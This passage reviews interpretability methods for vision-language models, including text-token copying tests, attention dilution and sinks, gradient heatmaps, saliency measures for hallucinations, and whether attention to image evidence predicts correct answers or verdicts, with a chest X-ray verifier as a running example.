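In these tests, a model might use the route through the text only when the researchers block the other one. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They ran a model on two images with the same question but different answers, then copied the text tokens' vectors from one run into the other. If the model then gives the answer from the run the vectors came from, it was using image information stored in the text tokens.

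With natural photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers followed the copied text in 91% of questions about the spatial relation between two objects, but in only 3% of questions about what an object was. The model normally recognised objects by attending directly to the image. But when the researchers blocked the final position's attention to the image, recognition accuracy didn't fall, because the model could use the route through the text instead. Copying therefore shows which connection a model normally uses, even when blocking shows that the model can answer without it.

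Object recognition also shifted towards the text route when the prompt listed the possible answers, with about the same accuracy. Rewording the prompt without changing the task or the answer format didn't have this effect. A verifier's prompt also limits the answer to "correct" or "incorrect", while the generator's prompt is usually open. The verifier's final position could therefore attend less to the image because the information reaches it through the text, though Salazar and colleagues didn't test verification prompts.

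*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different method. It estimates how much of the information behind a prediction comes only from the image and how much comes only from language. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-only share fell through the layers on all six tasks, and the language-only share rose sharply in the late layers.

Researchers still infer from low attention that a model neglects the image. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared attention scores for visual and textual tokens on medical image questions from VQA-RAD and concluded that the model under-used the image. Their method, *CMID*, raised accuracy on the dataset's yes/no questions from 61.8% to 66.9%. But it works by comparing the model's outputs when different parts of the image are masked, so the gain doesn't show that low attention caused the errors.

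### Attention at different output words

In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) tracked attention through whole responses. They gave four models (two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL) an arithmetic puzzle and an unrelated photograph of a fruit, and asked for one sentence naming the fruit and another answering the puzzle.

Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit. It was low to moderate over the words before the name and dropped at the puzzle's answer. When the researchers reversed the order of the two tasks, the peaks moved accordingly.

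The peak was important for the answer. Cutting off the image at the fruit's name lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 64.9% to 15.0%. Cutting it off during the lead-in words did not lower accuracy, which was 70.9%.

Another test gave the models a photograph and a caption that disagreed about a spatial relation, and asked them to state both the relation in the image and the one in the caption. Increasing attention to the image throughout the response lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on the image's relation from 24.3% to 15.1%. Increasing attention only at the first word of each relation, to whichever source that relation came from, raised this accuracy to 52.9%.

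Attention weights depend on both the word the model has just written and the word it is about to write. After the model writes "strawberry", attention to the image stays high for another step, even if that step only ends the sentence. Attention to the model's own earlier words also grows as the response goes on, which leaves less for everything else.

In the X-ray example, the generator's content word, "right", describes something in the image, as "strawberry" does, while the verifier's verdict word, "correct", describes the candidate. The two words also follow different text. The findings of Gupta and colleagues suggest that attention to the image could be lower at the verdict word even if the verifier had used the image properly. They didn't study verdict words, so the size of the difference is unknown. Averaging over the whole output doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier also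 writes a confidence and an explanation, and the explanation may have its own peaks in attention.

### How to compare the two roles fairly

A fair comparison needs more than two prompts. These four would separate the main effects:

| Prompt | Task | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer the question | None |
| B | Answer the question | Unrelated text |
| C | Answer the question | The candidate, with filler |
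| D | Judge the candidate | The candidate, with instructions |

Prompts B, C and D should have the same number of tokens. The difference between A and B then measures the effect of length, and the difference between B and C measures the effect of including a proposed answer. Only the difference between C and D would be evidence that checking lowers attention to the image. Each prompt should be tested in several wordings, since differences between wordings could be as large as the effect.

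The image and question should come first in all four prompts. Their vectors will then be the same in every condition, because later text can't affect them. The roles can therefore differ only in the text that follows.

The output word should also match across the two roles. With a yes/no question, such as whether the effusion is on the right, the model can reply "yes" or "no" in both roles, after the same preceding token. Half the candidates should be "yes" and half "no", so that agreeing with the candidate doesn't always mean reporting a finding. Open questions don't allow matching output words, because the model replies with a content word in one role and a verdict word in the other.

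To remove dilution, one can compare the weight on the image with the weight on the question's tokens, which appear in every prompt:

$$R = \frac{\text{image weight}}{\text{image weight} + \text{question weight}}$$

The softmax divides all weights by the same total, which cancels out of $R$. If 20 of the text tokens in the dilution example belong to the question, $R$ is 57.6 / 77.6, or 74%, whether the input has 40 text tokens or 120. Studies should report the weight on sinks separately, using the same list of sink tokens for every prompt, and show the results by layer and by model.

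Even then, a lower $R$ at the output position could mean that the verifier gets its image information through the text tokens. Researchers could check this with the copying test, running prompts C and D on pairs of images that call for different answers and copying the text tokens' vectors between the runs. If the verdicts in D followed the copied vectors more often than the answers in C did, the verifier would be relying more on image information in the text tokens. That would explain a lower $R$ without the verifier ignoring the image.

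## Gradient heatmaps and gradient-weighted attention

Attention weights alone don't show whether the output would change if a given token were removed. Gradients come closer to showing this, but different methods of turning them into a heatmap can give very different pictures of the same model.

### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map takes an output score $f$ and gives each patch or image token $x_j$ the length of its gradient:

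$$g_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced such maps for image classifiers in 2014, with the score of the predicted class as $f$. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the maps are often noisy and fail to pick out the relevant region. The later method SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging gradients over many copies of the input, each with small random changes.

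*Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) was an early application of gradient analysis to these models. It computed the gradients of a model's response with respect to its inputs and normalised them. In its example, the model wrote a wrong number, "12". The gradients on the image were minimal, and those for the "1" fell mostly on the space before it. The paper concluded that the model had drifted away from the image, and the lazy-verifier study made much the same inference three years later.

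Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and others published in 2017, uses a layer inside the network instead of the input. Each channel $k$ of the layer has a value $A^k_{uv}$ at every image position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions to get a weight for each channel, and then adds up the weighted channels:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

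Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A patch with channel values of 2 and 1 gets 0.8. A patch with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the formula replaces with 0. The second patch is therefore black on the map, even though it lowers the score. If $f$ is the score for the verdict "correct", the map leaves out the evidence against the candidate, which a verifier most needs to find.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

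Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined attention and gradients for transformers. In layer $\ell$ and head $h$, they multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight and keep the positive products:

$$G_{ij}^{(\ell,h)} = \max\left(0,\ \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}}\right)$$

The product of an attention weight and its gradient estimates how much the score would fall if the weight were zero and nothing else changed. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts the method to models that write text and describes it as picking out connections that the model uses and that help the current prediction.

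This helps with attention sinks. A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

If a token's value vector is close to zero, the gradient with respect to its attention weight is too. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.01 gets a score of 0.006, while an ordinary patch with a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 1 gets 0.02. Attention alone would score the sink 30 times higher than the patch.

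The estimate is still rough because softmax weights add up to one, so removing one would raise the others. The map also depends on which rows of the attention matrix it includes. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses only the last token's row, so its maps are likely to miss image information that reaches the answer through the question's tokens. It also gives more weight to heads whose gradients are stronger on image tokens than on text. This weighting makes sense for locating an object, but it is a poor way to measure whether a verdict came from the image or the text.

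### Saliency and hallucinated words

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, multiplied attention by gradients to separate correct words from hallucinated ones, meaning words that don't match the image. (They are a different team from the one that studied attention sinks.) Their measure, LVLMs-Saliency, starts from the cross-entropy loss on a chosen word, $\mathcal{L} = -\log p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. For each head, they multiply the attention matrix $A$ by the loss gradient, entry by entry, and take absolute values:

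$$S^{(\ell,h)} = \left| A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \right|$$

They keep only connections to the same or earlier positions, add up the heads, and divide by the size of the resulting matrix:

$$\bar S^{(\ell)} = \frac{\sum_h S^{(\ell,h)}}{\left\lVert \sum_h S^{(\ell,h)} \right\rVert_2}$$

The score of a word at position $P$ is the average of this matrix over a set of layers $\Lambda$ and a set of earlier positions $J$:

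$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|\,|J|}\sum_{\ell \in \Lambda}\sum_{j \in J}\bar S^{(\ell)}_{P,j}$$

Because of the absolute values, a connection that makes the word less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

In the paper's main example, Qwen2-VL-7B describes a photograph of an old-fashioned room and mentions a "striped wallpaper pattern in shades of blue, white, and red". "Wallpaper" is correct, but "blue" is a hallucination. The attention maps for the two words look alike, but the saliency maps show that "wallpaper" has strong saliency to the words before it, while for "blue" this saliency drops sharply.

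The researchers then measured about 12,000 human-labelled words. The table gives the average saliency from the previous output token to the current one, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.472 (0.136) | 0.664 (0.158) | 0.508 (0.124) |
| Hallucinated | 0.193 (0.087) | 0.355 (0.103) | 0.224 (0.095) |

If the values are normally distributed, a randomly chosen correct word would have higher saliency than a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 95% to 97% of the time, which would make saliency an excellent detector of hallucinated words.

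Another result from the same data is hard to reconcile with this. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the words into ten bins by saliency, hallucinations made up 68% to 76% of the lowest bin and still 18% to 28% of the highest, which starts at 0.9. The saliency of a hallucinated word from LLaVA-1.5 would have to be about eight standard deviations above the average to reach 0.9, so the top bin should contain almost none. Perhaps the bins use a different scale.

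### Saliency to earlier words is not saliency to the image

The set $J$ determines which tokens the score covers. For LLaVA-1.5, it starts after the 35 system-prompt tokens and the 576 image tokens, so the score excludes the image. Zhang and colleagues describe $J$ as the previously generated tokens, but the formula would also include the question if it comes after the image.

In the paper, a "well grounded" word is one that depends on the words before it. Low saliency in this sense doesn't show that the model neglected the image, and could even mean that the model relied on it more. Each value is relative to the size of the whole matrix, so when saliency to earlier words falls, a larger share of the total lies elsewhere, possibly on the image tokens. A colour word that the model takes directly from the photograph might well depend less on the preceding words than "wallpaper" depends on "striped".

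In the 2023 example, the hallucinated digit depended heavily on the token just before it, whereas in the 2026 study, weak dependence on the preceding token indicates a hallucination. Both can be right because the studies use different measures, but strong dependence on text can't be a general sign of error if weak dependence is also one.

Zhang and colleagues also used the score to reduce hallucinations. As the model generates text, their filter rejects any candidate word whose score is below 0.6 times the recent average. If every candidate fails, the model uses the one with the highest score. A second step, which needs no gradients, multiplies the next word's attention to the most recent words by 1.15 in LLaVA-1.5 and 1.20 in Qwen2-VL.

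| | Descriptions with an absent object | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unmodified | 48.0% | 84.0% |
| with the attention step only | 38.4% | 87.3% |
| with the filter only | 36.5% | 87.4% |
| with both | 35.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, unmodified | 25.0% | 87.6% |
| with both | 19.3% | 89.0% |

In LLaVA-1.5, the attention step alone achieves most of the gain by giving text more weight relative to the image. This is surprising if hallucinations come mainly from too little attention to the image. But doubling the attention to recent words, with the filter still on, reduced POPE accuracy to 57.8%.

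To test whether low saliency causes hallucinations, the researchers took correct words with high saliency in LLaVA-1.5 and scaled down what they call the words' saliency output. At a factor of 0.2, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object rose from 35.6% to 56.0%. But researchers compute saliency from a model, and the model doesn't use it while writing, so the experiment must have weakened some other quantity. The description doesn't make clear which. The researchers also report no comparison with weakening low-saliency words, which might do similar damage.

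Some hallucinations have high saliency, such as a wrong answer Qwen2-VL-7B gave when the right answer was a traffic cone. Zhang and colleagues attribute some such errors to the model's confidence in them. A verifier that confidently accepts a wrong answer could be making the same kind of error.

The score isn't well suited to verdicts. In the format that Jin and colleagues used, the verdict comes straight after the label "Verdict:", so the label is the only earlier output. A measure of dependence on the image has to use the image tokens. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with nearly the same product of attention and gradient. It takes the loss on the model's whole answer and, for each image token, averages the absolute value of the product over layers, heads and answer words.

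### One map for a whole response

A generator's answer may be a sentence, and each word in it has its own map. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, combines these maps into one. For each word $t$, the method computes the positive products $G^{(\ell,h)}$, with the word's logit as the score $f$. (A logit is the score a token has before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.) It then averages the heads in each layer, giving more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive:

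$$E_\ell = \sum_h w_\ell^h\, G^{(\ell,h)}$$

Each row of $E_\ell$ is rescaled so that it adds up to one. Each layer also has a weight $\alpha_\ell$, which is larger for layers with larger gradients and for deeper layers. Starting from a matrix $R$ in which every token is relevant only to itself, the method works up through the layers:

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)\,R$$

Multiplying by $R$ propagates relevance through intermediate tokens, so a patch gets some relevance even when its information reaches the output through the question's tokens.

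The last step adds up the image parts of the rows for all the words in the response, $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\tilde R_{\text{image}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{Y}} \beta_t\, R(t, \text{image}), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{Y}} p_k\, a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the word's probability and $a_t$ is its average relevance to the prompt. In one of Shen's examples, a model describing several dishes mentions noodles that aren't there. The map for "noodles" highlights an area with nothing like noodles in it, but the model had given the word a low probability, so it adds little to the combined map. The weighting would not reduce the contribution of a wrong word this way if the model had given it a high probability.

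Shen compared the maps of Qwen2.5-VL-32B with maps of where people look when answering the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.250 for GLIMPSE and 0.015 for raw attention. For the method of Chefer and colleagues, it was 0.171 with only the last 12 layers and −0.153 with all of them. Removing the preference for deeper layers from GLIMPSE changed its correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. The model and its answers were the same in every case, so the choice of layers alone can decide whether a map resembles human attention. (Resembling human attention is also no guarantee that a map reflects what the model used, which takes tests such as deleting the highlighted patches.)

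### Why a confident verdict can have a dark heatmap

Suppose a verifier can reply only "correct" or "incorrect", with logits $z_c$ and $z_w$. Let $d = z_c - z_w$. The probability of "correct" is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

so $\log p = -\log(1 + e^{-d})$. The slope of this with respect to $d$ is $e^{-d}/(1+e^{-d})$, which equals $1 - p$. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the image are

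$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla d, \qquad \nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla d$$

The term $\nabla d$ shows how the image affects the balance between the two verdicts. The factor in front of it depends only on the model's confidence in its verdict.

| Probability of "correct" | Factor for $\log p$ | Factor for $p$ | Factor for $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
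| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |

If two verdicts have the same $\nabla d$ but probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99, the second verdict's heatmap is 40 times darker when the score is the log-probability, and about 24 times darker when it is the probability. The maps are equally bright when the score is the difference between the logits. Cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, so its gradient has the same $1-p$ factor as the log-probability's. The problem also arises over a full vocabulary, where the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$ times the difference between the chosen token's logit gradient and a weighted average of the others'.

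The dark map is accurate for tiny changes to the image but can mislead about large ones. At $p = 0.60$, $d$ is about 0.41, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 4.60. If blacking out the effusion lowers $d$ by 5 in both cases, the probabilities fall to 0.01 and 0.40, and both verdicts flip.

The choice of word affects the map's brightness just as much. The gradient of the log-probability of "incorrect" is $-p\,\nabla d$. When the verifier accepts an answer with a probability of 0.99, the map for "incorrect", the word it didn't write, is 99 times brighter than the map for "correct", but the two maps have the same pattern.

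Using the logit $z_c$ by itself avoids the factor, but a patch that raises both logits by the same amount is then bright on the map even though it has no effect on the verdict. The difference $d$ cancels such shared effects, so it is the better score for a two-option verdict.

Saturation could therefore explain Jin and colleagues' dark verifier heatmaps, and perhaps some of the gap in mean gradient activation, if their score was a log-probability and the verdicts had higher probabilities than the answers. It can't explain the gap in the image saliency fraction, assuming this is a share of a total, because saturation multiplies the image and text values by the same factor and leaves their shares unchanged.

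Integrated gradients, another older method, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. *GrAInS* (2025), which notes that plain gradients can saturate, gives the formula for an input $x$ and a baseline $\tilde x$, such as a blank image:

$$IG_j = (x_j - \tilde x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde x + a(x - \tilde x)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,da$$

The scores over the whole image add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$. Suppose $f$ is $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the verifier gives to "correct", and the baseline $\tilde x$ is a blank image. If $p$ is 0.50 with the blank image, the total is 0.18 when the real image raises $p$ to 0.60 and 0.68 when it raises $p$ to 0.99, so the more confident verdict now has the larger total. But if $p$ is already 0.98 with the blank image, a rise to 0.99 gives a total of only 0.01. The method can thus distinguish confidence that comes from the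 image from confidence that comes from the text, although the result depends on the choice of baseline.

### Reading two heatmaps side by side

Even with the right score, how a heatmap is drawn can create or hide a difference. Suppose three patches have values of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.04 for the generator and 0.010, 0.005 and 0.001 for the verifier. On a shared colour scale, the verifier's map is nearly black. Dividing each map by its own maximum turns both sets of values into 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the maps look identical.

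Xiao and colleagues normalise the colours within each panel, so readers can compare the locations of bright areas across panels but not their brightness. Normalisation can also make noise look meaningful. If all the values in a map lie between 0.0010 and 0.0012 and the colours are stretched to cover that range, some patches will look as bright as the strongest patch in any other map.

A map can be dark even after division by its own maximum. If one patch has a value of 1 and the other 575 have values near 0.02, the picture is almost entirely black. The darkness comes from a single extreme patch and does not indicate how large the total is.

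Some methods remove a map's overall strength before a colour scale is applied. The division in LVLMs-Saliency and the row rescaling in GLIMPSE both cancel any factor shared by the whole map, including $1-p$. *GRAIL* (2026), which scores the tokens in a text model's reasoning, takes logarithms of gradient-based scores and then standardises them. If every score in one map is 40 times smaller than in another, its natural logarithm is about 3.7 lower, and subtracting each map's average removes the difference. These methods can show which parts of an input matter most, but not whether one map is weaker overall than another.

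The maps may also cover different amounts of output. If the generator's map averages over a ten-word answer and the verifier's covers only the word "correct", the generator's map will usually look fuller just because it includes every part of the image that any of the ten words depended on. The maps are easier to compare when each comes from a single word that decides the answer, such as "right" in the generator's reply and "correct" in the verifier's.

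A caption for a pair of maps from the X-ray example could answer most of these questions: "The maps show the gradient of the logit difference between 'right' and 'left' (generator) and between 'correct' and 'incorrect' (verifier), at the word shown. The word's probability is 0.71 in the generator and 0.97 in the verifier. Colour shows the length of the gradient for each patch, on the same linear scale in both panels. We drew the example at random from 500." Without the last sentence, the reader can't tell whether the pair is typical or the most striking one the researchers found.

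## Does attention to the right region go with a right answer?

People may trust a model's answer about a chest X-ray more when the heatmap is bright over the fluid. The lazy-verifier explanation depends on a similar idea, that wrong verdicts come from too little attention to the image. Two studies have compared attention with correctness. One measured how sharply a model's attention was focused, and the other whether it fell on the part of the image that held the answer.

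### Sharp attention and right answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether focused attention predicts correct answers, using a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe. A month later, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described the same study. It lists the same seven authors plus two more, links to the same code and reports the same main figures, so it isn't an independent replication. Mann and colleagues' ICLR 2026 conference abstract mentions more than 50,000 samples, but both full papers calculate the attention results from 3,090.

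The models are LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are small and old by 2026 standards. The 3,090 questions are 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, 90 open-ended ones from LLaVA-Bench, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations.

For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention to each image patch over heads and answer words, then rescaled the averages to sum to one. The first measure, spatial entropy, is the entropy of these shares, calculated with the formula that Huang and colleagues used. It is 0 when one patch has all the attention and 6.36 when LLaVA-1.5 spreads it evenly over its 576 patches. For the second measure, $C_k$, the researchers took the strongest patches that together hold 30% of the attention, counted the separate groups they form on the grid, and subtracted one, so a single group scores 0.

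Neither measure predicted whether the answer was right. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for $C_k$ (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024).

Pooling these figures can hide relationships that run in opposite directions. Mann and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that sharp attention should help with a question about one object but not with a question about the whole scene. The results also differ by model. The best combination of attention features explained under 1% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL but 8% for PaliGemma, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28.

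A larger classifier did better with LLaVA's attention. The researchers trained a small neural network on the full attention maps from all 32 layers to predict which answers were right, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person couldn't see it by judging how focused the maps look.

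Because the rescaled shares always add up to one, a model that gives the image 2% of its attention can have the same entropy as one that gives it 60%. The correlations show that the spread of attention within the image doesn't predict correctness, but they don't measure the amount of attention to the image, which is what the lazy-verifier claim is about.

### The dog's collar

Mann and colleagues illustrate their result with a photograph of a dog in a red collar on a surfboard. Asked whether the dog had a collar, PaliGemma answered "No". Its attention had a single focus and an entropy of 0.321, among the lowest 15% in the dataset, so anyone judging by sharpness would have trusted the answer.

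They then used the logit lens, a method that shows which word a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The score for "Yes" rose over the first ten layers, then fell sharply by layer 14. So the model seems to have had evidence for the right answer partway through and lost it later.

The entropy in this example is suspiciously low, though. An entropy of 0.321 means that a single patch received at least 72% of the attention to the image (the largest share can't be below $e^{-0.321}$), while a dog on a surfboard usually covers many patches. The researchers describe the attention as being on the dog, but such concentrated attention could also come from an attention sink. If sinks cause much of the sharpness in these maps, that would help explain why sharpness doesn't predict correctness. The model also gave "No" a probability of only 54.6%, so its low confidence already suggested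 that the answer might be wrong.

The researchers' general explanation for such failures is "symbolic detachment". In LLaVA, attention to the image becomes sharp at layer 2, and its entropy then changes little until the final layer. The image tokens' vectors also change little through the middle layers. Mann and colleagues conclude that the attention maps are left over from an early stage of processing. But entropy can stay the same while attention moves between patches, and text tokens can keep drawing information from image tokens whose vectors are no longer changing.

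### Better predictors of a right answer

On the POPE questions, two other signals predicted correctness much better than the focus of attention. The table gives AUROC values from the first paper.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer given | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
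| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

To measure self-consistency, the researchers had the model answer each question ten times with some randomness and recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. Self-consistency doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, a model that always confuses the picture's right with the patient's right would give the same wrong answer about the effusion all ten times.

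A hidden state is the vector a model holds at one position after a given layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors, here to predict whether the answer is right. The high scores on POPE only partly carry over to other questions. On two other benchmarks, VQAv2 and TextVQA, the probe beat the model's own output probability in only three of six comparisons. On POPE itself, a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620.

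Some of the probe figures also look like mistakes. The second paper reports the same three values for LLaVA-Bench as for POPE, to three decimal places, although LLaVA-Bench has 90 open-ended questions and POPE has 1,000 yes/no questions. For PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench, the first paper reports 0.834 and the second reports 0.738.

Mann and colleagues also disabled individual neurons (single entries in a layer's vector). Disabling the five that mattered most to the probe in LLaVA's last layer lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while disabling five random ones had no effect. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, disabling about half of the neurons in one layer changed accuracy by two points at most. They concluded that LLaVA depends on a fragile late bottleneck and that the other two models spread the same work widely.

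This test gives only weak support for that conclusion. LLaVA answered 200 questions, so a drop of two points is four questions. The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of disabling a single neuron. Its text and table report no effect, but a figure caption gives an average drop of 30.1%.

Attention can matter to the answer even if it poorly predicts whether the answer is right. Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma.

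### Attention to the evidence before a wrong answer

Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, wherever it falls. Testing whether it falls on the right region requires images with that region marked. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Liu team that built LLaVA) used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the part of each image that answers the question. They counted a patch as evidence if it overlapped a box.

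They compared the average attention per evidence patch with the average per other patch, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers, evidence patches received more attention in both groups, a pattern they call "seeing but not believing". In one example, the model attends to the right text on a product but adds "nano receiver" after the brand name "Logitech", probably because the two often appear together in training data.

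Liu and colleagues (2025) don't report what share of the wrong answers follow this pattern. A group average can be higher for evidence patches even if the model missed the evidence in many cases. Liu and colleagues also don't report how much weaker, if at all, attention to the evidence was when the answer was wrong. That comparison would show whether attention goes with correctness.

They do report how well attention picks out the evidence over all answers, again as an AUROC, which here is the chance that an evidence patch gets more attention than a patch outside the boxes. With the best layers chosen for each model and some cleaning of the maps, the averages over four sets of questions ranged from 0.79 to 0.85. The choice of layers made a large difference. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the chosen layers gave 0.79, while averaging over all layers gave 0.57. A study that averages over all layers could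 therefore miss clear attention to the evidence in a few of them.

AUROC can be high even when the evidence gets little of the attention. Suppose an image has 576 patches. Twenty evidence patches have an attention weight of 0.002 each, four sinks have 0.171 each, and the other 552 have 0.0005 each. The AUROC is 0.99 because each evidence patch outranks every other patch except the sinks, but the evidence gets only 4% of the attention.

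### Highlighting what the model attended to

If a model attends to the evidence but fails to use it, making the evidence more prominent might help. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method called Visual Evidence Augmentation. They first used 100 questions to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For each new question, they averaged the attention in those layers, removed isolated bright patches and blurred the result into a smooth mask. They then multiplied each pixel by

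$$0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde e$$

where $\tilde e$ is the mask's value at that pixel. Pixels with a value of 1 stay as they are, and pixels with a value of 0 lose half their brightness. The model then answers the question again using the new image.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Attention used for the highlight |
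|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B's |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B's |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Its own |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Its own |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Its own |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Its own |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B's |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B's |

The average gain is 5.7 points. However, half of the models used highlights based on a different model's attention, because extracting their own took too much memory. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, could come from a stronger model's highlights marking evidence that the weaker model had missed. The four models with their own highlights gained 5.5 points on average, so using another model's highlights doesn't explain the whole effect.

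The researchers also changed the prompt along with the image, telling models to "only use words from the picture", especially from the highlighted region. All four sets of questions ask about text in images such as receipts and documents, and the scoring requires an exact match, so this instruction could raise the score even without highlighting. A comparison prompt that told models to focus on the relevant evidence raised scores by only 0.1 points on average, but it didn't tell them to copy words from the picture.

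Some of the gain probably comes from the image. An earlier method, AGLA, gained 4.4 points on average in the same tests. It masks the regions that a Grad-CAM map marks as irrelevant and combines the outputs for the original and masked images.

Even so, the gain doesn't show that the models had perceived the evidence the first time. Attention to a patch means the model gave weight to that patch's token, but the token may not contain the detail needed to answer the question. A model could find the line with the total on a receipt but be unable to read the digits. Darkening the surroundings changes the image that the vision encoder processes, and the encoder may then produce clearer tokens for the same line. The original error could therefore have arisen in the encoder or later in the language model.

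### Attending to evidence and using it well

Attending to evidence and using it well are separate steps, which gives four combinations. The table shows what each might look like in the X-ray example.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the fluid | The model finds the fluid and names the correct side | The model finds the fluid but confuses the picture's right with the patient's |
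| Little attention on the fluid | The model guesses correctly | The model goes by the wording of the question and guesses wrongly |

For the lazy-verifier explanation to hold, low attention to the relevant region must be common among false acceptances, and errors must be more frequent when attention is low than when it is high. Suppose a verifier judges 200 incorrect candidates, half with high attention to the relevant region and half with low. If it accepts 70 in each half, attention makes no difference, even though 70 of the errors came with low attention. If it accepts 50 with high attention and 90 with low, the explanation fits, even though 50 of the errors came with high attention.

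The two studies mostly document cases where the model attends to the right region but gives a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found models attending to the evidence before answering incorrectly. Mann and colleagues judged that attention was tightly focused on the right object in about 15% of LLaVA's failures on POPE. In one case, the model was asked if there was a chair, attended only to the chair, and answered "No".

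But the other 85% of LLaVA's failures include every case in which its attention was diffuse, divided or in the wrong place, so most of its errors may have come with poor attention to the evidence.

Mann and colleagues also report scattered attention in about 22% of right answers, mostly to questions about a whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day. This figure is harder to interpret because they describe the sample as 100 failures on POPE, which shouldn't include right answers, and POPE asks about objects, not the weather. It is still reasonable to expect scattered attention with right answers to such questions, since signs of rain can be spread over an entire photograph. Testing the lazy-verifier explanation would require counting all four combinations on one set of questions, which neither study does.

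### From answers to verdicts

Both studies had models answer questions rather than judge a candidate answer. POPE comes closest to verification, because deciding whether there is a chair in a photograph is much like checking the claim that there is one. However, LLaVA's error of attending to a chair and then denying it was there would correspond to a false rejection, while the medical verifiers' main problem is false acceptance.

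For many false acceptances, it isn't clear which region is the right one. Suppose the candidate describes a fracture in an X-ray that shows none. No patch contains the fracture, so the verifier would have to check every bone before rejecting the claim. Broad attention would be appropriate here, and a sharp focus could indicate a poor check.

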